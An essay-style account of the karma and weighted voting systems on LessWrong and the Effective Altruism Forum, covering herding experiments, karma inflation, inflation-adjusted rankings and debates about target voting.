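*Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, whose title means "weighted voting must be destroyed", is mainly about status. Czynski believed that people do most things for status, even when they sincerely think otherwise, and that seeking status distorts their idea of what is true. Strong votes from prominent users put their favorite writing on the front page and at the top of comment sections. Readers then take a high score as social proof, treating other people's approval as evidence.

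Czynski was most worried about common knowledge, meaning something that everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. A false belief can work this way too. In the party game Hive Mind, players write six answers to a prompt and score points for matching other people's answers. If the prompt is "insect", a good player writes "spider" because each player expects the others to write it, even though everyone at the table may know that a spider isn't an insect. Czynski argued that LessWrong's users could similarly behave as if famous authors were always right while privately understanding that those authors make mistakes.

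This is why Czynski called the system a catastrophe "even if the big names are almost-always right" and thought letting people hide scores was useless. Czynski guessed that about 5% of users hid them, and argued that even if 90% did, each would assume that everybody else could see the scores.

One reader asked why weighted voting was to blame, since people would defer to famous authors anyway. Czynski replied that weighting extended those authors' authority from what they wrote to everything they upvoted. But votes are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell from a comment's score what Yudkowsky, for example, thinks of it. Czynski's argument works only if readers assume that high scores reflect prominent users' opinions, and nobody has measured how many do.

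Other replies focused on the lack of evidence. One commenter, who thought the benefit of listening to better judges might outweigh the harm from social proof, pointed out that poor writing on LessWrong would not show that weighting was harmful, because weighting might be hiding even worse writing. They guessed that any problem with quality came from users' limited ability to produce and refine good ideas, and that equal votes would make the site slightly worse. Another commenter asked for a few examples of excellent posts by little-known users with strangely low scores, and Czynski did not list any.

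The closest thing to an example was a post about public relations by a well-known user. Czynski thought it was poorly reasoned and had received a lot of praise but hardly any serious argument. The staff member who defended the voting system agreed that the post was not especially rigorous, but thought it deserved upvotes for correcting a common mistake. They disagreed about what upvotes were for, so the post's high score doesn't show that anyone deferred to its author.

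The staff member's list of newcomers who had become prominent is weak evidence about conformity, because those newcomers could have gained prominence by writing what established users already believed. One of them, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout), later wrote a detailed complaint about how LessWrong displays scores.

Maxwell, almost certainly the commenter who said he had first proposed weighting, came to agree with Czynski that social proof was a big downside. He didn't think it necessarily outweighed the benefits, and he doubted that it explained everything Czynski disliked about the site. He wrote that if he were starting a new forum, he would experiment with no votes.

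In 2023 Czynski claimed vindication, saying that groupthink on LessWrong was out of control and that people were changing what they did and believed in order to look respectable to outsiders. Czynski admitted to not having predicted that respectability would be the goal, and thought voting was probably a major cause but acknowledged that it might not be. A simpler explanation is that newspapers and governments were taking an interest in the dangers of AI by 2023, which gave people on LessWrong a new reason to care how they looked to outsiders, whatever voting system the site used.

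### Two camps

The feedback claim is easier to test with arithmetic. Suppose everyone in a camp of 60 people and a camp of 40 casts a strong vote for their own side. If all votes are equal, the larger camp outscores the smaller by 1.5 to 1. If members of the larger camp have 5,000 karma each and members of the smaller have 1,000, their strong votes are worth 8 and 6 points respectively, and the larger camp wins by 480 to 240, or 2 to 1.

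The standard reply, which Lee also gave, is that the roughly logarithmic scale slows the growth of voting power. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum had raised the problem in 2018, before that site adopted the scale. If one viewpoint had 50% of the voting power and two others had 30% and 20%, the user expected the smallest to keep shrinking. A team member answered that the forum's leading users had about 5,000 karma after several years and would need 30 to 50 times as much engagement to reach the top of the scale. He added that moderators could promote a thoughtful post if voters had neglected its viewpoint.

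The two camps in the table show how well this reply works. Members of the smaller camp earn karma half as fast as members of the larger one.

| Karma per member, larger camp | Karma per member, smaller camp | Strong votes | Totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 8 and 6 | 480 to 240 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 9 and 7 | 540 to 280 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 25,000 | 11,000 | 10 and 9 | 600 to 360 | 1.7 to 1 |

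The larger camp's lead in karma grows from 4,000 to 14,000 per member, but its advantage in votes shrinks.

The reply fails if the smaller camp is losing karma. Someone who falls from 1,000 karma to 499 goes from a 6-point strong vote to a 4-point one. If this happened to all 40 members of the smaller camp, the totals would be 480 to 160, or 3 to 1. To reach the same ratio by gaining karma, members of the larger camp would need 12-point votes, which require 75,000 karma per person. Downvotes can therefore entrench a majority far more quickly than upvotes can. If everyone in both camps cast a strong vote on a comment from the smaller camp, it would end at about −240, and the author of three such comments would lose more than 700 karma.

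Real votes are much less extreme than this, since few comments attract a hundred voters and most people use strong votes sparingly. But the downvotes Jacobs received on his older writing were a mild version of the same thing.

If all votes were equal, the majority would still win, and the smaller camp's comment would still end up at about −20. The clearest effect of weighting is that an established minority can beat a newer majority. If 45 people have 8-point votes and 55 have 6-point votes, the 45 win by 360 to 330.

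Weighted votes can produce conformity only if karma correlates with opinion. *Revisiting the karma system* argued that it does, because the most active users are likely to be the people most committed to a movement and its beliefs. In the discussion that followed, a commenter complained that people who warn of groupthink rarely give an example. Someone replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. In their view, many effective altruists misread the paper it came from and took the thesis to show that AI was extremely likely to kill everyone. Even if that is right, people could have picked up the mistake from friends or from researchers they trusted, rather than through karma.

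In LessWrong's second annual review, the voting results were similar for high-karma users and all voters, which is weak evidence that high-karma users did not have very unusual tastes.

### Random votes on other sites

Researchers have studied herding much more thoroughly, mostly on sites where all votes are equal. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reported that 1,942 of them got the downvote and that readers later cast 308,515 votes on all the comments, or about three per comment.

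The next person to see a comment with the random upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. Later readers didn't cancel out the effect, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average than the control group's. The random downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other readers offset these with upvotes, so there was no similar lasting effect.

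The researchers also wanted to know whether the extra upvote had changed people's minds or just attracted more generous voters, and they had records of how the same users voted on many comments. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the random votes led more people to vote but did not especially attract those who usually voted positively. The same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a real change of opinion.

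Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found none under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who had earlier run well-known experiments on social influence, wondered whether upvotes and downvotes had different effects because the mood on that site was generally positive.

In a later study of Reddit, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. They voted up to an hour after choosing each item and checked its score four days later, subtracting their own vote before comparing the results.

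| Random vote | Posts or comments | Effect on final score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 93,019 posts | +11.02% |
| Downvote | 93,019 posts | −5.15% |
| Upvote | 96,486 comments | No clear rise in the average |
| Downvote | 96,486 comments | −37.4% |

(The number of posts or comments includes all three groups, each about a third of the total.)

The two experiments found nearly opposite effects on comments. An upvote helped a comment on the first site but made little difference on Reddit, while a downvote did lasting damage only on Reddit. The most likely reason is how the sites ordered comments. Unlike the first site, Reddit sorted them by popularity and by default showed only the top 200, so a comment that started badly could drop out of view before anyone could correct its score.

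The Reddit result therefore mixes two effects, because readers may copy a low score or never see the comment. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites research by Hogg and colleagues, who found that social signals affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position and its content did.

Hiding scores is another way to separate these effects. Since 2013, Reddit has let each community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) compared 68 matched communities about programming and data science, some with visible scores and some with hidden ones. If visible scores cause people to pile onto early comments, hiding them should encourage longer discussions, but the researchers found little or no evidence that it did. Communities with hidden scores had more comments,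 both good and bad, but fewer that took real effort, such as those containing code. Moderators chose the setting themselves, so other differences between the communities may explain part of the result.

### What this implies for LessWrong

LessWrong resembles Reddit more than it resembles the site in the 2013 experiment, because it puts high-scoring comments first and collapses low-scoring ones. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, suggested that this sorting and collapsing would make the bias worse on LessWrong. The Reddit results support this for downvotes but not for upvotes on comments.

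Neither experiment tested a vote worth more than 1 point. Nobody knows whether a score of 9, after one 8-point vote, influences readers more than a score of 2 would. They may only notice whether the score is positive. But a larger vote does move a comment higher on the page, since a comment with 9 points appears above every comment with 8 or fewer. Weighting is therefore more likely to affect which comments people read than how they judge them.

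Every post by an established author also gets the author's own automatic strong vote, which acts something like the random upvote. This is a better fit than the argument about common knowledge for Czynski's complaint that famous names filled the front page.

The only randomized test on LessWrong took place in 2012, when all votes had equal weight. *LW anchoring experiment* describes how Gwern opened a second account and tossed a coin whenever he published a post. Depending on the result, he used the second account to leave a comment beginning "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not enough math". He recruited other frequent authors to do the same and recorded each post's score a month later.

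Eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points, and nine with a negative comment averaged 21. Much of the gap comes from one post by Scott Alexander that scored 120, without which the positive group averaged 33. With only 17 posts, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.11, or 0.20 without Alexander's post). Gwern still thought the comments probably had some effect, because a sample this small could only have reached significance if the effect were implausibly large.

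The account cast no votes on the posts, so this tested whether readers follow a stranger's stated opinion. They didn't always do so. The "Downvoted" comments themselves averaged about −6 points, while the "Upvoted" ones stayed close to zero, so LessWrong's readers seem to have punished lazy criticism more than lazy praise.

Some users also react against high scores. In the discussion of Turner's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, one user said that a high score made them more eager to find a serious flaw, since exposing it would earn more status. Another said they were more willing to write a long rebuttal if many people had upvoted a mistake. These users, like the voters who downvote a good comment because its score looks too high, push scores in the opposite direction from herding.

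Turner objected that readers see a comment's author, karma and agreement score before they read it, which makes it harder to form their own opinion. Habryka replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs scores to choose what to read. Someone else argued that it was rational to trust people with a good track record. The reply was that a reader who relies on other people's approval adds no independent judgment, so their vote makes a score look better supported than it is.

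One participant suggested settling the question by hiding scores from a random group of users. Another, who had spent hundreds of hours on such tests, replied that he had learned basically nothing useful from them. The evidence from LessWrong has therefore not advanced much since 2012.

People who want to judge for themselves can already hide scores. The old site had a setting called the anti-kibitzer, which also hid authors' names. One early user found that some good arguments came from people he had dismissed as trolls. *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* offered a script that did the same on the relaunched site, and GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, has the feature built in. But readers who hide scores still see comments in the order set by votes. One user who tried the feature after joining lost much of their motivation to read anything,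 and switched it off about a week later.

### Criticism and silence

The scores of critical posts are hard to interpret as evidence of conformity. *The Perils of Popularity* accused LessWrong of rewarding whatever its majority already believed, but gave no data. One commenter joked that the more negative the post's score, the more successful it would be. By that reasoning, no low score could count against the post's argument, but readers might just have thought the post was weak.

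Criticism of the community has often done well. Karnofsky's criticism was popular on the old LessWrong, and the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum were all about the community, a category that includes much of the criticism of it. This doesn't show that someone who rejects one of the community's central beliefs gets a fair hearing. A proper test would compare the scores, with and without weighting, of posts of similar quality for and against such a belief. The sites have the voting records to make this comparison, but neither appears to have published one.

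The best source on self-censorship is a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* (Pinsent, 2024), which asked people what stopped them from posting. The user mikbp said that readers often downvoted posts outside the movement's mainstream very early and without explanation, so the posts disappeared and writing them felt useless. mikbp had also seen good posts get very little karma and similar posts by well-known people later get a lot. Brad West thought readers were especially critical of ideas unrelated to causes the movement already supported.

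Most of the others gave reasons that had little to do with unpopular opinions. JJ Hepburn found posting stressful every time, wasted hours checking for karma changes and felt each downvote far more than an upvote. Elisabeth Rieger worried that somebody had already written about the ideas that were new to her. Another participant thought senior people stayed away because they had no time to answer long, well-written but mistaken comments, and because the forum's enemies might use a careless sentence against them.

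In his first four months on the team, the forum's content manager had seen less harsh criticism than he expected. He said readers usually downvoted an unsuitable post quietly instead of attacking it. Jason, the user who compared strong downvotes to cutting off debate, wasn't sure this was better, because people who got unexplained downvotes were often confused and frustrated.

These answers about reluctance to write on the forum come from people who still wrote there, so they may leave out those whom downvotes had silenced completely. They do suggest how weighting could make the problem worse. A single 6-point downvote can take a newcomer's post on LessWrong to −5. According to Turner's discussion, the site hides posts at that level by default, even from the page that lists all posts. If all votes counted equally, it would take downvotes from six people to have the same effect.

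Strong votes can also rescue a post like this. Habryka said he frequently used them on posts and comments that had "accidentally triggered someone", and often withdrew his vote once other readers had upvoted them. How an unpopular newcomer fares may therefore depend on whether a second powerful voter thinks the first one was unfair.

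## Karma inflation

Karma inflation is a rise over time in the scores people give to writing of the same quality. Strong votes can raise or lower a post's score, but readers upvote far more often than they downvote, so stronger votes mostly raise scores. In *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of LessWrong made in May 2026, only 4.1% of 45,933 posts had a negative score.

Average karma may rise because posts have improved, not because of inflation. Inflation may also have nothing to do with weighted votes. If twice as many people read a site, the same post gets about twice as many votes. In *Is reddit experiencing "upvote inflation"?*, Olson (2014) found that upvotes were much harder to collect on Reddit in 2008 than in 2014, although every vote there counts equally.

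Karma inflation also depends on the number of posts, since posts compete for the same readers. Olson noticed that Reddit's users cast about 8 million upvotes a day throughout 2013, with no growth. If that continued while people posted more links, he expected a growing share of posts to get no attention. In 2022, a critic of the Effective Altruism Forum's voting system likewise thought some inflation there was self-evident unless the number of posts had grown faster than the number of users.

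### What goes into a score

A score depends on how many people vote, how strong their votes are, how many of them upvote, and the author's self-vote. If upvotes and downvotes are equally strong on average, then

score = self-vote + votes × average strength × (share of upvotes − share of downvotes)

where "votes" leaves out the author's own. Suppose an author's self-vote is worth 5 points and 30 other people vote, with an average strength of 1.5 points. If 90% of them upvote, the score is 5 + 30 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 41. Raising the average strength to 2 points brings the score to 53, but so does raising the number of voters to 40. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

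Votes can get stronger without any change in the rules or in anyone's opinions. Imagine that twenty readers like a post, and that 15 of them cast normal upvotes and 5 cast strong ones. If they have 900 karma each, their normal votes are worth 1 point and their strong votes 5, so they give the post

15 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 40 points

Some years later, the same readers have 5,000 karma each and like another post exactly as much. Their votes are now worth 2 and 8 points, and they give it

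15 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 70 points

On the old LessWrong they would have given each post 20.

Two thirds of the increase from 40 to 70 happens when the readers reach 1,000 karma, when their normal votes double in value and raise the total from 40 to 60. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 karma adds only 10 points, and even if all twenty readers reached 100,000 karma, their total would be 95.

The first weighted system inflated scores more than the present one. Every vote from someone with 900 karma was worth 4 points, so the twenty readers would have given 80 points. Splitting votes into normal and strong halved that total to 40.

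### A weak feedback loop

Inflation can compound because the karma thresholds for stronger votes stay the same while scores rise. An author who gets 70 points for a post instead of 40 reaches each threshold sooner and then casts stronger votes on other people's posts, so those people also gain karma faster.

The loop is weak because the thresholds are far apart. If scores across the site rise by 75%, as in the example, someone who would have collected 3,000 karma collects 5,250, and their strong vote is worth 8 points instead of 7. If this happened to all twenty readers, they would give a post 70 points instead of 65, which is 8% more. An extra 8% of karma rarely takes anyone over another threshold, so the loop adds little after the first round.

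The feedback loop is strongest among people approaching 1,000 karma. A 75% increase takes anyone with at least 572 karma past 1,000, and a group of twenty such readers would then give 50% more points. But this can happen only once per person, since normal votes never exceed 2 points. Self-votes don't contribute to the loop because they don't increase user karma. New users also keep arriving with 1-point votes, while some veterans leave.

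Inflation helps newcomers by letting them reach a given karma total with fewer posts. An author needs 25 posts to reach 1,000 karma if each earns 40 points from other people, but only 15 if each earns 70. In the discussion of *Sort forum posts by: Occlumency (Old & Upvoted)*, a 2022 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user worried that the gap between old and new users would keep growing. Another replied that the highest-karma users had joined in many different years, the top two in 2017 and 2019.

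Someone in the same discussion suggested updating every old vote automatically whenever the voter's karma rose. This would remove one cause of inflation, since a reader's votes on old and new posts would weigh the same. It would also strengthen the feedback loop. If a reader reached a new threshold, all the posts they had ever upvoted would gain points. This might take some of those posts' authors over a threshold, and then the authors' old votes would need updating too.

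The participants argued about whether a computer could keep up with this. One initially thought it was intractable, but another pointed out that the process must stop, because nobody can climb more than sixteen steps, and that the wide gaps between thresholds would make each round of updates much smaller than the last. The first user largely accepted this but raised a better objection, which was that someone's early votes deserve more weight if high karma shows they always had good judgement, but not if they developed it while earning karma.

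### Inflation before weighted votes

People complained about karma inflation on the old LessWrong, where every vote was worth 1 point. In an argument about whether to let only users with at least 1,000 karma vote in some part of the site, one person wrote that reaching 1,000 was getting easier as LessWrong grew, and that comparing older and newer articles clearly showed inflation. Another agreed and blamed the number of new users voting. They remembered that in the early days comments very rarely got as many as five upvotes, and suspected that most old comments with higher scores had received some of their upvotes from later readers.

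Weighting can't have caused any of this inflation. The likely cause is a growing audience, and the inflation apparently stopped when the audience stopped growing. In 2014 a user charted the scores of posts in the site's Discussion section. The number of posts and the total karma readers gave each month had both fallen since 2011, but the average karma per post looked fairly steady. The user guessed that fewer visitors were casting fewer votes on fewer posts.

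The charts left out posts with a score of zero or less, so they would not have shown an increase in unpopular posts. One commenter asked whether a few very popular posts were keeping the average up, which a median would have shown.

Karma may even have deflated while the average score stayed steady. Another commenter complained that standards kept rising, so that writing once good enough for the main section now went into Discussion, and writing once good enough for Discussion went into an open thread. If so, a post of a given quality probably scored lower than before.

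The best evidence for this is a single anecdote. LessWrong ran an annual survey, and users who completed it customarily posted a comment saying so, which others upvoted. One user noticed that their own comment earned less karma each year. Since the comment hardly changed, its karma could be compared across years, somewhat as economists track prices with a fixed basket of groceries. But the karma may have fallen only because more people were posting the same thing.

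### After the relaunch

In November 2018, Said Achmiz published graphs of LessWrong's activity since its founding. A developer responded with the team's own graphs and warned that the rise in karma was mostly inflation from the new voting system and didn't mean much. Someone else then plotted the ratio of karma to comments, which shifted noticeably at the relaunch. The developer thought this was mainly because self-votes had changed and votes carried more weight on average. He suggested counting votes instead of points, but acknowledged that this would treat upvotes and downvotes alike.

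*Data Analysis of LW*, which tracked posts, comments, votes and views, found that all of these except comments had recovered from a "Great Decline" in 2015–2017. Because there were more votes for every comment, the ratio of karma to comments could have risen somewhat even if all votes had kept the same weight.

The relaunched site's stronger votes did not always produce higher scores than the larger number of votes on the old site. *Forum karma*, which introduced a tool for exploring users' scores, prompted one longtime user to look up their ten highest-scoring comments, eight of which were from before the relaunch. The user attributed this partly to old quotation-sharing threads, where karma was easy to earn, and partly to people voting much more back then.

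The Effective Altruism Forum offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because its old votes reportedly kept their original weight. In 2021 a user calculated the average score of each month's posts, using data on about 5,000 posts. The average rose over the years, sharply around December 2018, about when weighted votes arrived, and then levelled off for about two years. The levelling off fits a weak feedback loop, but greater competition for votes could also explain it, since the forum published more than three times as many posts in 2020 as in 2018.

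A few figures from that forum suggest how strong the average vote became. A popular post from 2014 had 70 points from 69 votes in 2019, and later had 179 points from 125 votes. The 56 additional votes therefore brought 109 points, or 1.9 each. In 2022 a post by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had over 500 points from about 250 votes. These averages are close to the 2 points per vote in the twenty-reader example at 900 karma, and well below the 3.5 points at 5,000. (Downvotes lower the averages slightly.)

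The typical LessWrong post still has a low score. In 2025 the team ran Inkhaven, a residency where writers published daily. *Metric haven* reports that this increased the number of posts by 57%, from 477 to 749. Over the same period, the median score of posts by people not taking part fell from 16 to 13. The vote scale hadn't changed, so the most likely cause is that readers had more to read and voted on less of it. One reader said the volume wore them out.

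Self-votes can also make up much of an ordinary post's score. If a post has the median score of 16 and its author has 10,000 karma, 9 of those points come from the author's own vote.

### Inflation-adjusted rankings

Inflation makes a list of the best posts of all time lean towards recent ones. In 2022, *Sort forum posts by* pointed out that 32 of the Effective Altruism Forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old, and that the top three had all appeared within the past month. The forum's developers soon added an inflation-adjusted ranking, which divides each post's score by the average score of posts from about the same month:

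adjusted score = score / average score for the month

Dividing each post's karma by the average for its month can change how posts rank. If the average was 10 in one month and 40 in another, a post with 100 points from the first month scores 10 and ranks above a post with 300 points from the second, which scores 7.5.

Users liked the feature, but one soon complained that it corrected too little. Most of the top posts were still about a year old or newer, and four of the first ten or so were from the previous three months. The user suggested dividing by the average karma of each month's best posts instead.

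This would help because a growing forum attracts many unremarkable posts as well as more readers. For example, in a quiet month the average might be 10 and the best post might have 60 points, for an adjusted score of 6. In a busy month years later, ten excellent posts might have 200 points each and 190 ordinary ones 10 each. The average would be only 19.5, so all ten excellent posts would get an adjusted score of 10.3 and rank above the quiet month's best post. The ordinary posts would keep the average low while the excellent ones benefited from the larger audience. Another user recommended measuring how many standard deviations a post was above its month's average, which would account for the wider spread.

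The adjustment can also overrate old posts, because it uses the date of the post rather than the dates of the votes. The 2014 post that went from 70 to 179 points gained more than half its score from later readers with stronger votes, but the ranking divided the total by the average for 2014. Few other posts from that month would have attracted so many late votes. One author said a post of his from 2015 had stayed at around 10 points for most of its existence, then gradually rose to 59 after the new system arrived. It ranked second for its year in the 2021 analysis, which used the same method, though he was fairly sure it hadn't been especially popular when he wrote it.

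*Sort forum posts by* had proposed a method that avoids this problem. Each month, the forum would divide a fixed pool of points among all posts, old and new, in proportion to the karma they received that month. High-karma voters would control a larger share of the pool but couldn't make it bigger, so stronger votes would cause no inflation. Posts that people kept reading and upvoting for years would rank highest.

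A fixed pool has its own bias, since a vote cast in a quiet month would count for far more than one cast in a busy month. Ten points would be 2% of the pool if readers gave out 500 points that month, but only 0.02% if they gave out 50,000. The proposal therefore included making the pool somewhat larger in busy months and experimenting to find the right amount.

Dividing a post's score by the number of people who read it would correct most directly for audience size. A LessWrong developer said the team had tried a similar ranking but struggled to design a good way to display it. Someone with access to the view counts warned against making them public because authors would write to attract views, which he considered a very poor sign of quality.

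### Comparing scores from 2012, 2019 and 2025

A simpler approach is to compare each post with others from the same year. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists each year's posts by score. The table below gives the 2025 scores of posts at different ranks in its lists for 2012, 2018 and 2019.

| Place in the year | 2012 | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
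| 50th | 101 | 126 | 149 | 330 |
| 150th | 55 | – | 87 | 185 |
| 200th | 47 | 63 | – | 160 |

The 2025 estimates come from GreaterWrong's list for March 2025. March is about a twelfth of the year, so the score of its fourth-best post, 339 points, is an estimate for roughly the 50th-best post of the whole year. The same method works fairly well for 2019, when February's fourth-best post had 138 points and the year's 50th-best had 149.

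The estimates are probably 10–20% too high, because March 2025 had an above-average 38 posts with at least 100 points. GreaterWrong lists 170 such posts for January to early June, or about 33 a month. There were only 116 in all of 2019.

The score needed for a given rank therefore rose by about half between 2012 and 2019, then roughly doubled by 2025. The combined score of February's top three posts also doubled, from 673 points in 2019 to 1,346 in 2025.

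Recent posts have had much less time to collect votes, though extra time makes little difference to most posts. Eight posts from March 2025 appear in lists from both June 2025 and February 2026, and their combined score rose only from 772 to 785 in those eight months. A few classics are exceptions, so a year's highest scores are a poor guide to inflation. The highest-scoring post of 2012, Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, had 610 points, far more than any post from 2018 or 2019.

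The increase from 2012 to 2018 is surprisingly small, given how much stronger votes had become. If the average vote in 2018 was worth 2 points, the 50th post of that year needed about 63 more upvotes than downvotes. The 50th post of 2012 needed about 100, assuming its votes still counted for 1 point each. Fewer people may have been voting in 2018, even though stronger votes kept scores up.

The doubling since 2019 probably came more from a larger audience than from greater vote weight. In the twenty-reader example, every reader had to go from 900 to 5,000 karma to raise a score by 75%. Doubling the score through vote weight alone would take even larger gains, which LessWrong's average voter is unlikely to have made while the growing interest in AI was bringing in newcomers with weak votes. Vote counts would settle the question, and *lesswrong 260509* includes one for every post, but its published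 summary does not break them down by year.

Ranking posts within a year removes the effects of vote strength and audience size, as long as these changed little during the year. The same rank can still reflect different quality in different years. If LessWrong published twice as many excellent posts in 2025 as in 2012, 50th place was harder to reach in 2025. Using percentiles instead would help only if the number of ordinary posts had also doubled.

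Even so, a post's rank within its year is a much better guide than its raw score. A 2012 post with 101 points ranked in the top 50 for its year, while a 2025 post with the same score ranked only about 170th by early June.

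## What karma scores measured

Comparing a post's karma with that of others from the same year shows how well it did with that year's voters, but not why they voted as they did. A high score could mean that readers wanted more writing like it, agreed with it, thought it was good, or admired its author, or that many people saw it.

Quality, agreement, enjoyment and the wish to see more of the same often don't go together. A careful argument for a conclusion that most readers reject may be excellent and win little agreement. People can enjoy a joke without wanting to see more like it, and a joke contains nothing to agree with. News about an AI company may get five times as many readers as a proof, and a famous author's rough notes may get votes that the same notes by an unknown author would not.

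The *LessWrong FAQ* tells readers to upvote what they want to see more of, an instruction that applies to individual posts and comments rather than to users. A reader who follows it can upvote a post for raising a good question even if the post contains an error. One user therefore argued that anyone judging LessWrong by its high-scoring posts should read the comments too. In one case under discussion, a comment objecting to a post scored one point higher than the post.

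In practice, people vote for many different reasons. Raymond Arnold, one of the site's developers, wrote in *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, a discussion that the user Rafael Harth started, that some people vote liberally, others vote rarely, and some upvote whatever they agree with. Arnold called karma "a vague, kludgy approximation that seems to mostly output reasonable things" and advised people not to worry too much about its exact meaning. That is sensible advice for sorting comments, where mistakes do little harm, but it is less reassuring when the same votes also decide who gets a 9-point strong vote.

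### Approval and readership

Suppose 200 people read a post and 20% of them give it a normal upvote worth 1 point. Another post has only 50 readers, but 80% of them upvote it. Leaving out the authors' own votes, both have the same score:

200 × 0.20 = 40

50 × 0.80 = 40

Readers of the second post liked it far more, but nobody could learn this from the scores or from the vote counts, which are also the same. If nobody downvotes, then

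score = readers × share who upvote × average vote strength

One participant in Harth's discussion gave nearly the same formula, "karma = appeal × visibility", and complained that something only slightly better than mediocre could score very highly if enough people saw it.

The scores of old posts are especially hard to interpret. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum said in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* that every old post with a low score made them wonder whether readers had found no value in it or few people had been around to vote.

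Dividing votes by views would help. The user who suggested this for LessWrong's comments also gave a formula that allows for small numbers:

estimated approval = (upvotes + a) / (views + b)

Here a/b is the average approval rate across the site. If that rate is 20%, a could be 2 and b could be 10. The post with 200 readers then gets 42/210, or 20%, and the post with 50 readers gets 42/60, or 70%. A comment that one person has seen and upvoted gets 3/11, or 27%, instead of 100%, so a single upvote can't move it to the top of the page.

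Even an approval rate would not isolate quality, because people choose what to read. Most people who open a post about decision theory already like the subject. A more sensational title would bring in readers who don't, and the approval rate would fall without any change to the text.

Posts about the community received less than a third of the karma on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 but took all of the top ten places. The forum's staff thought this was because everybody there has opinions about the community, while only some people can follow a post about forecasting or animal welfare. They imagined an author who gets a few votes for a post about a problem with randomized trials and many more for a quick complaint about the forum's font. That author might conclude that the forum's users cared more about fonts than about trials.

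One reader thought this was partly a good thing. To her, a high score meant that a post was probably both interesting and accessible to non-specialists. In her experience, few high-scoring posts were bad, but plenty of good posts scored low.

### Voting towards a target score

Harth asked his question after strongly downvoting a post that he would have upvoted if its score had been lower. He thought the post was good but its score was too high. He usually voted to move a post's score toward what he thought it should be. A moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, speaking only for himself, described the same habit. He might have downvoted one short post if its score had been above 60, but he left it alone because its score was 1.

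Arnold called the alternative to target voting blind voting, in which readers ignore the current score and vote on their own opinion. If 100 people read a comment, think it is slightly good and vote blind, it ends up with 100 points. If they all think it deserves 10 points and vote only to bring it there, the first ten upvote it and the other 90 don't vote. It would still have 10 points with a thousand readers, so target voting can remove much of the effect of readership on scores.

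A user called jimmy made this case in reply to Harth, pointing out that voters have few ways to express how much they like something. Under blind voting, a post that everybody thinks is barely worth an upvote will beat one that half its readers think is enormously important. He said that target voting instead produces the median of the scores people think the post should have.

This is roughly right if there are many voters and they arrive in no particular order. If 60 readers think a comment deserves 10 points, 40 think it deserves 50, and all of them cast 1-point votes, the score quickly reaches 10. After that, votes from the 40 raise it and votes from the 60 bring it back down, and it usually finishes between 10 and 15.

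But the median doesn't show how much a minority loves a post. The 40 enthusiasts in this example had almost no effect on the score. Someone replied to jimmy that if 45% of readers love a post and 55% think it mediocre, target voters will drag it down to a mediocre score. Under blind voting, the 55% would mostly abstain and the post would do well. Harth himself usually didn't vote on posts he got nothing out of, since other people might have got a lot out of them, and he downvoted only when he was confident that the consensus was wrong. Target voters who do the same are unlikely to drag down specialist posts.

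The final score also depends on the order of votes. If the 60 readers who favored 10 points all came first, ten of them would upvote and 50 would do nothing, and the 40 enthusiasts would then take the score to 50. *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score* gives an example in which even the sign of the score depends on the order. Twenty people want to downvote a crackpot article, twenty think it deserves exactly zero, and five like it for its one interesting idea. If the five vote first, the twenty who want zero then cancel those upvotes, and the downvoters take the score to −20. If the groups vote in the reverse order, the score falls to −20, returns to zero and ends at +5. If everyone ignored the current score when voting, the article would end at −15 in any order.

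Arnold thought the system would correct such accidents, because people who return and see that a score has drifted too far can change their votes. The objection was that hardly anyone wants to revisit old discussions to adjust votes.

Mixing blind and target voting gives target voters extra power. Suppose 100 readers all think a comment is good, but 40 of them are target voters who think it deserves 10 points. If everybody voted blind, it would score 100. If the two groups arrive in random order, it scores only about 30, because most of the 40 see a score above 10 and downvote. One participant opposed target voting for this reason, arguing that anyone who gives votes a private meaning gains influence at the expense of people who follow the official instruction.

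Arnold thought he was following that instruction. A score determines how long a post stays on the front page and which comments come first, so he took wanting to see "more" of something to mean wanting it to get more attention than it already had. He rarely downvoted good comments. Usually he just didn't upvote them, though he sometimes withdrew an upvote, for example from a joke that had 5 points when he voted and later reached 70. He also feared that if everybody voted without considering the current score, mildly bad comments would end up at −80 and the site would feel very punishing. His opponent doubted this would happen, because readers have different thresholds for voting. He thought a comment good enough to persuade 100 people with different standards to upvote it would deserve its score.

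Some users also voted differently depending on the current score. One voted on simple reaction when a post had between 1 and about 25 points, and strategically outside that range. Another would downvote an unhelpful answer to zero but no further, because a negative score seemed to mean that the answer was actively harmful.

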